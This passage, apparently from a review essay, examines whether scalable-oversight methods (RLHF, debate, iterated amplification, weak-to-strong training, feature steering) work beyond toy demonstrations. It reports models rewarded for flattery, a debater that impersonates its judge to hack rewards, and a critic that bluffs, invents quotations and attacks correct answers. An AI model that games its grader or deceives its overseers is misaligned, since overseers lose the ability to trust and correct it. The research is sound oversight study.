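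The researchers could see the gripper illusion for themselves and correct it by adding a few lines to the scene. In this experiment, they could recognise the deception only because they had an answer key, and there is no comparably simple fix for a persuasive argument about a passage the reader has no time to check.

### Models that know they have a grader

A modern language model can contain a good deal of information about how developers train and test such models. It might therefore learn to infer what its grader wants and do that, even when its users want something else. Simulated robots such as Hopper could not have shown this danger, because they had no information about being watched.

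As long as the grader rewards what users want, ordinary tests won't distinguish a model that serves the grader from one that serves the users. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture a system manipulating its reward model, because the models they used were not capable enough. They warned that their formulas might stop holding once systems can do this.

### Two ways to read the record

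On one reading, preference learning's practical success went well beyond what the backflip demonstration could justify expecting. Someone who had seen only a one-legged robot had little reason to predict that the same method would make a language model more useful than one a hundred times its size. Christiano hoped for something like this because of his view of where AI was going. The robot added evidence only that collecting enough human feedback would be practical.

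On the other reading, the 2017 demonstration left out the hardest part of preference learning, because a backflip is easy to judge. The later failures came mostly from tasks that were harder to judge. Labellers rewarded copied sentences because these were quick to check, ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and hurried evaluators accepted bad arguments. These failures don't contradict the 2017 result, which didn't include evaluators who could easily be wrong.

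Both readings are correct because they concern different properties. The second matters more for the future, since people will want to use AI systems for work they cannot check. The method's record may also look worse later, because researchers notice failures only when someone can tell that the evaluators were mistaken.

| Property | Backflip | Harder tasks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can teach what they cannot specify | One person taught a backflip | Labellers taught models to summarise and follow instructions | Carried over |
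| Feedback is affordable | 900 comparisons in under an hour | Tens of thousands of comparisons, but little computing compared with the original training | Carried over |
| People must give feedback throughout training | Yes | Batches between rounds of training were enough for summaries | Changed |
| The behaviour extends to cases nobody judged | Not tested | Good news summaries after training on Reddit posts, and a few successes with French and code | Some evidence |
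| More training against the reward model keeps helping | No limit appeared | Quality peaked and then fell for Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues | Failed beyond a certain point |
| Approval means that people got what they wanted | Anyone could see the flip | Copied summaries and the GPT-4o update won approval for the wrong reasons | Failed in some cases |
| Training does not make mistakes harder to spot | Not tested | Mistakes became more convincing for Wen and colleagues, in a disputed setup | Unsettled |
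| People can supervise work that nobody can check | Not tested | No experiment with an answer key can test this directly | Untested |

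## Did debate carry over to text, human judges and training?

Debate has helped human judges answer questions about real text when the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not. It helps less reliably when the judges can see all the evidence. In training, an opponent can delay when a system learns to fool its judge, but the opponent may learn to bluff.

In the digit game, the players could not fake a pixel, the judge saw almost none of the image, and a search program chose every move. Researchers have since removed these features, though rarely one at a time. They have also used "debate works" to mean three different things: that a judge who hears a debate gives more correct answers, that training a system on the judge's verdicts makes it better at its task, or that a debater's best strategy is to be honest.

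The digit game was evidence that debate would help a judge answer. It also gave some support to the claim about honesty, since the honest player beat every lie on 88.9 percent of the images in the game's most favourable version. It provided no evidence about training, because nobody trained the players.

### Real text, with the passage hidden from the judge

The first experiments with text used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to argue for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the two answers. Neither one round of arguments nor two made the judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short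 extracts from the passage did help, which suggests that the judges needed evidence more than arguments.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people again played the debaters, and they could supply that evidence by quoting from a story the judge could not see. Much as with pixels in the digit game, neither side could invent a quotation, but either could pick a misleading one. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

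The judges' mistakes show why the opponent mattered. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. A judge in that position cannot tell whether the adviser is hiding evidence or has none to hide. In debates, the honest side could present the evidence without being asked, so the mistakes were of other kinds. In 38 percent of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25 percent, the judge had stopped the debate after one round.

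*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. For each turn, the model wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and a program kept the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 percent for people who saw only the question. AI judges reached 76 percent, compared with 48 percent. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which Irving and colleagues had hoped for.

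In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges got 161 of 953 decisions wrong across debates and consultancies. Most of the errors in debates occurred because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore help judges further, but Michael and colleagues warn that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

The benefit seen in the digit game carried over here. A judge who lacks the evidence does better when two rivals choose what to reveal, whether the evidence is pixels or sentences. But the judges in these experiments still lacked evidence that the debaters had, and a good quotation often settles a question about a story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. So some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking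 arguments.

### When the judge can see everything

An overseer may see the same proof or computer program as a much more capable AI system and still be unable to follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

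The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made its own logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge did not use this information. The digit judge could not fail in this way, because each new pixel fed directly into its calculation. The other 12 concerned questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading.

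Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate does help such a judge. A proposer model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model read the problem and the whole exchange, then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, they ran consultancies in which the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. This is a fairer test than assigning the proposer a random answer to defend, which handicaps consultancy by forcing it to argue for things it would not have said.

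The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of models and made no measurable difference for two other pairs. One of the three gains fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. This error matters more in training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the system to produce more like it.

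The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

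Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the unsuccessful pairs also used less capable models, so general ability may explain the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and described the condition as a threshold of ability the judge must pass. Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019 that human judges might face such a threshold.

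Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the later rounds reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. The theory behind debate relies mainly on those later rounds, which are supposed to narrow the dispute until the judge can check what is left. These results are therefore good evidence that showing a judge an independent critique helps, but weak evidence for the theory.

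### People who already hold an opinion

Irving and colleagues had worried about judges who start out convinced of something false. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, using human judges with mainstream or sceptical views and AI judges given personas with similar views. Debate did better than consultancy, and according to Carro and colleagues, the AI judges with personas were more accurate than the human judges.

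Carro and colleagues then ran a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and several AI judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. For each pair, two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

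The 507 people were split across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. With consultancy, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. The debate group happened to start well below 50 percent, so its members would on average have risen to 50 percent if they had ignored the debate and guessed the second time. Some of the rise may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments. The two groups also finished only nine points apart, and with so few people that gap could easily be due to chance. In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 percent of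 the time, but the group was too small to rule out guessing.

People's confidence after the debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Of the people who read a debate about the question they were judging, 61 percent were right. Among the 28 percent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three quarters were right. An overseer could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to check again.

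The results with AI judges were inconsistent. Carro and colleagues tested some judges without assigning them a belief about the topic, and instructed others to hold a true or a false one.

| Judge | Belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | None assigned | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None assigned | 92.9% | 96.0% |
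| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None assigned | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None assigned | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None assigned | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Half true, half false | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Half true, half false | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The models without an assigned belief had probably seen many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. That doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge in the table, fell to the level of guessing. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate tended to strengthen whichever belief the researchers had assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when the belief was true and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was false. This may be partly because the researchers asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind for good reasons.

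Debate experiments often use AI judges in place of people because it is cheap. These results make that risky, since some models did worse with debates that helped people. Carro and colleagues caution that their questions were hard only because the topics were unfamiliar, and that no outside expert had checked the statements.

### Mistakes that judges share

A judge's mistakes do more harm when debaters can predict them. Suppose the restaurant owner misjudges one dispute in twenty because she is tired. Neither cook can exploit those mistakes, and over many disputes the better arguments still win more often. But if she always believes the cook who mentions his grandmother, both cooks will soon start doing so.

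Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on this distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs assumes that random errors average out during training, so only systematic errors, such as those caused by appeals to emotion, need to be limited. They acknowledge that it is hard to determine how low the limit must be. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested juries of varied judges as a possible remedy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, describe people's tendency to favour what they already believe as a likely source of such errors.

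Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. When they combined several people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing.

Among AI judges, the make-up of the jury mattered more than its size. In juries of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In juries of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion moved those juries towards the right answer. The experiment does not separate the effects of model and persona, but it supports the worry that copies of one judge will share its errors.

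### Arguments too long for anyone to check

The digit game lasted at most six moves, and the search program was good at finding the move that exposed a lie. In a long argument, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake.

The problem of obfuscated arguments came out of research at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes their work from the second half of 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the evaluator isn't an expert. They proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, so the opponent can't quietly change what a vague term meant. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments as a difficulty that cross-examination does not remove.

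A variation on the earlier debate about counting primes shows how it arises. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. The judge cannot follow the test and can check only one division.

1. Alice says that no number from 2 to 10³⁰⁰ divides hers. This would make it prime, because the smaller of two factors of a 600-digit number must lie in that range.
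2. She splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which, so he guesses.
3. They go on halving the range for about 1,000 rounds, and Bob guesses each time.
4. A single number remains. The judge tries the division, finds that it leaves a remainder, and declares Alice the winner.

Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so nobody can catch her hiding it. Bob could say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

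In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Irving and colleagues' theorem guarantees this by assuming the players have unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. With that power, Bob could also find the factor here.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is meant to work without Bob having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then has to say which of his estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob could say that each half has a 50 percent chance of being free of factors and that at least one half contains a factor. Alice does not know where the factor is, so she cannot offer a better estimate and gains nothing by making the argument longer.

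The protocol assumes stability, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Suppose Alice has an honest argument with 100 independent steps, all certain. If Bob rates each step at 99 percent, the probability that they all hold falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Each of his estimates is off by only one point, which is too little for Alice to expose easily. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions hold up despite such small errors.

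Buhl and colleagues describe another limit. People know some truths only from long experience with examples, as someone who cures hams may know from the smell that one has gone off. Such knowledge doesn't break down into smaller claims for a judge to check. They hope future protocols will combine the strengths of prover-estimator debate with those of cross-examination, which can handle this kind of knowledge.

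The theory also assumes that both players play close to their best strategies, and language models trained by reinforcement learning to play the two roles have not so far met its assumptions. We do not know how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice, because the experiments with stories, code and facts used short exchanges.

### Training systems through debate

For years, most debate experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate against itself on questions about passages hidden from the judge. This made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers. Training consultants to be more convincing did not improve the judge's accuracy. But the experiment did not measure whether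 debate training made the model better at answering questions itself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the model itself in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judges used in RLHF. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

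In the debate version, the model solves a problem as Alice and then criticises that solution as Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge sees only Alice's solution.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell while her reward kept rising, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured with reward models. Alice had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already reached a verdict. By 60 percent of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or Bob in nearly all her solutions. Kovařík and Carey had warned in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the judge, and Alice found one when there was no opponent to expose it.

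With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept roughly the same reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or 45 percent, of the 4.7-point gap between the last two figures.

The two-point gain is small, and the figures come from only four training runs with debate, three without it and one with correct answers. The steadier accuracy matters more, because developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked on a task with no answer key and may train for too long. A method whose accuracy stays steady under further training is much safer to use on such tasks.

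In early experiments without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge found convincing whether or not they were right, and he soon won almost every debate. The researchers then limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They believe that Bob would learn to exploit the judge in such training unless developers restricted him, but they concede that a short limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle error.

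Another group trained debaters on easier mathematics problems at about the same time. The proposer, Alice's counterpart, also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Better solutions are apparently still more likely than worse ones to survive unfair criticism, so a system can improve while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed partly because the other group's model could solve most of its problems at the start.

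Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism then made the verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy she reached with the normal judge. Her reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing may hold only for judges that do well without them.

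Other remedies did not help. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, as in preference learning, Alice learned to fool it faster. A critic that did not learn alongside her worked no better than no critic. This last finding is disputed. An experiment that imitated training by picking the best of many attempts found that a critic helped, but that optimising the critic added little.

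The theory of debate as a training method is at an early stage. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which a learner with access to a judge does best with a method other than a contest, and they defined a cooperative version of debate to study these cases.

### Is honesty the winning strategy?

Irving and colleagues meant debaters to choose their own answers, but most later experiments assigned the sides. When a debater is told to defend a wrong answer, the experiment can't show whether it would have chosen the right one, so a rise in the judge's accuracy is only indirect evidence about honesty. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes directly measuring how much better an AI system scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives.

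In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models first gave their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. The researchers then described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model and asked it to choose a side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like, but they were more persuasive when they argued for the views they had stated earlier. This fits the idea that lying is harder. The judge that decided the debates was told to be objective, so the experiment does not show whether pandering to a biased judge would have worked.

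Kenton and colleagues also tested honesty by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she soon learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as usual. Solving these problems was evidently an easier way to win than defending an error. But the same thing happened when Alice had no opponent, so the initial shift to correct answers did not depend on debate. Debate helped later by keeping her from turning to tricks.

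Bob's training rewarded him only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The researchers had told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training. By the end, he rarely conceded anything. With the weaker judge, he often falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues his side whatever the facts, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The comparison makes sense if the aim is a reliable signal for training Alice, but it gives up the hope that honesty would be the best strategy for both players. Alice and Bob are also one network with two sets of instructions, so the network that developers would release has practised bluffing too. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training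 on deception to future work.

In Kenton and colleagues' study, when the judge was the weaker one, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution, which the judge could have checked by reading it. No one could have predicted this from the digit game, because its rules allowed only true evidence. Michael and colleagues kept a version of that rule when they let debaters quote the story, but Kenton and colleagues did not.

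## Did the showcase tasks of other methods carry over?

The backflip and the digit debate are famous, so they may not be typical. Iterated amplification, weak-to-strong training and feature steering give some idea of how other methods fared. Researchers introduced or publicised each of these three with a small demonstration, and there are published results for each on harder tasks. Requiring such results excludes methods that everyone dropped after the demonstration, so these three may not be typical either.

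### Iterated amplification: splitting a question into easier ones

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, asks copies of an AI system to answer them, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer on its own, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. Nobody has to supply the correct answers to the hard questions.

One of the five toy problems used by Christiano and colleagues resembles a dinner at which the guests change seats after every course, following a fixed chart. The system has to work out where a guest will be sitting after many moves. Suppose the chart sends the guest in seat 1 to seat 3, and the others from 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. To find where the guest from seat 1 ends up after 13 moves, the method splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1:

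1. Where is a guest from seat 1 after six moves? Seat 3.
2. Where is a guest from seat 3 after six moves? Seat 5.
3. Where does the chart send the guest in seat 5? Seat 2, which is the answer.

The system answers the first two subquestions, and the third can be answered by looking at the chart. Early in training the system answers at random, so the combined answers are correct only for questions about two or three moves, which can be answered from the chart alone. Once the system has learned those, the combined answers for four to seven moves are correct too, then those for eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63 moves among 64 seats.

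The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. Learning to split a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

A hand-coded program split up the tasks, but Christiano and colleagues thought that people could split up real ones, because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. For example, to choose between two designs for a transit system, copies of the AI system could separately estimate costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly. If ten copies working together did even 10 percent better than one, the system would have something to learn from.

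However, few real tasks are as easy to split as these toy problems. The answer to each subquestion is a single seat number, which contains everything the next step needs.

### Splitting up a novel

Many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use iterated amplification. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues ran a large test on language in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels.

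A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one remained. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts with each other at different levels of this process. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had been given for that step, so they never had to read the whole book. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

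For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15 percent received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

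Part of the problem was that mistakes built up from one level to the next. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. The seating problem had a mild form of this, with the combined answers at each level slightly less accurate than the system's own answers at the level below, because one wrong subanswer could make a combined answer wrong. The system still learned to solve the problem.

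The splitting also lost information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model reported a marriage proposal because it had not read the rest of the chapter. Chapter summaries, unlike seat numbers, also leave out things that may matter later. Wu and colleagues worried that the final summary could miss themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary.

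More training at the higher levels did not fix this. Models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last large model trained on whole books was worse than the one before it.

The experiment showed that people can usefully supervise work on a text they haven't read, but it tested only part of iterated amplification, because a fixed rule again split up the task. A book is already in order and easy to divide into passages, whereas someone planning a transit system has to decide what the subquestions are. The researchers also did not train a model to summarise a book in one step, which would have been the last stage of the original method. Wu and colleagues considered it an open problem which tasks people can split up at all.

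### Weak-to-strong training: learning from a worse teacher

Iterated amplification is meant to improve the supervision, while weak-to-strong training is designed for poor supervision and depends on the system doing better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

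performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling model gets 90 percent, the gap is 30 points. A student that only matches the supervisor has recovered none of the gap, and one that gets 72 percent has recovered 12 points, or 40 percent of it.

A student can beat its supervisor because it may already have the knowledge it needs. Suppose the restaurant owner leaves the tasting to a trainee, who marks some dishes as too salty and gets a fifth of them wrong. An experienced chef can still work out that the marks are about salt, and can then judge salt better than the trainee. But if the trainee marks every fish dish as too salty, the chef may conclude that the restaurant wants its fish bland.

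The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40 percent when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
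| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10 percent, and almost never over 20 percent | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The confidence reward made a large difference on the language questions. It encourages the student to keep its own answer when it is confident, even if the label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. No single technique worked on all three tasks.

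The third task amounts to training a reward model, so it is the closest to the method's purpose, and it produced the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without improvements, RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people. A summary of the paper that mentions only that GPT-4 outperformed a GPT-2-level teacher omits this half of the findings.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required correct answers, which nobody will have for the tasks the method is meant for.

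### How close is the analogy?

One of the two main reasons Burns and colleagues gave for why their results might look too good is that future models may easily reproduce human mistakes, because they will probably be very good at predicting what people say. The student models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating the small models that supervised them, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

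The students had also been trained on a lot of text in which people answer similar questions. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples as with full training, which suggests that the knowledge was already easy to draw out. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to reach. In a small check, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger image model previously trained without labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet.

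Follow-up work has mostly varied the setup. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returned to reward models and tested them on preferences that differed from their training data. As the title indicates, gains on the kind of preference used in training can disappear on another kind. This matters because a reward model for superhuman work would have to score answers unlike any that people had compared.

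Other researchers had the weaker model give advice instead of labels. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a weaker model rewrote a stronger model's answers to reasoning problems, and the stronger model learned from the rewrites. The stronger model averaged 65.6 percent, compared with 63.8 percent after reinforcement learning without such help. However, the advice drew on the correct answers, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on problems nobody can solve. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weaker model's criticisms helped a stronger one on both reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor criticisms helped less. They helped even in competition mathematics, where the critic alone solved 40 percent of the problems and the stronger model about 72 percent.

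A supervisor may have bad aims as well as limited ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a strong model can pick up the faults of a deliberately misaligned supervisor, but lacked suitable data to test how serious this is.

The basic effect therefore holds on many tasks. People will need a student that learns what they intend when they cannot check its work, and there is much less evidence for that. Every experiment described here had an answer key, at least for measuring the result.

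### How Golden Gate Claude worked

The first two methods train a model through its answers, while feature steering changes its internal activity directly. As a language model reads and writes, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Each number usually reflects many unrelated things, so researchers can't simply look for the one that represents a bridge.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then converts it back. It is trained to reproduce the original numbers accurately while using few nonzero entries. The entries in the longer list, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers don't choose these concepts in advance, so they have to label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them.

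To steer the model, researchers fix one feature at a chosen value, convert the list of features back into the model's own numbers and let the model continue. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reported finding millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and released an online version of the model for 24 hours with that feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

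Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity, different from asking a model to pretend or training it on new examples. The company said the same technique could alter features related to deception or dangerous code, and that with further research it might help make models safer.

The demonstration was good evidence that the feature was related to the bridge, because turning it up caused the model to talk about the bridge. But the model also brought up the bridge when it was irrelevant, which made the demonstration funny. Someone who wants a less deceptive model needs a change that affects only deception.

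### Does steering beat simply asking?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that the demonstration lacked. They tried to make two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. The concepts ranged from everyday topics to features of computer code. An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent.

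The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which falls steeply if any one is low. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5, while an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. A love story about a bridge might do well if the user had asked for a love story, but an answer that talked about a bridge and ignored the request would get 0.

The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

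| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Train a small set of added parameters on examples | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | Subtract the model's average activity on texts without the concept from that on texts with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
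| Word counts | Look at which words the text contains | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting steered the models far better than any feature did, and counting words detected concepts better than the features did. Turning features up further made the models follow requests less well. Wu and colleagues noted that earlier work, including Anthropic's study of social biases, had found similar results. They attributed part of the poor result to the features' labels, which a program had written and often described individual words rather than broader ideas. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

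The comparison with prompting is fair if the goal is only to control a cooperative model. It is less fair as a test of whether researchers understand the model, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting also gives no independent check on a model that might not do what it is told.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Sparse autoencoders might have been better suited to detecting a hidden danger. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with tricks that the detector had not been trained on. The researchers expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to handle new tricks better than one that could use any pattern in the data.

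Instead, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect, even on new tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit its training examples. With about 20 features, the detector did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information that mattered.

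The features did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless requests in their data were formatted differently, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Fixing this flaw may have helped the linear probe win. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the flaw in other ways, and they decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected the autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

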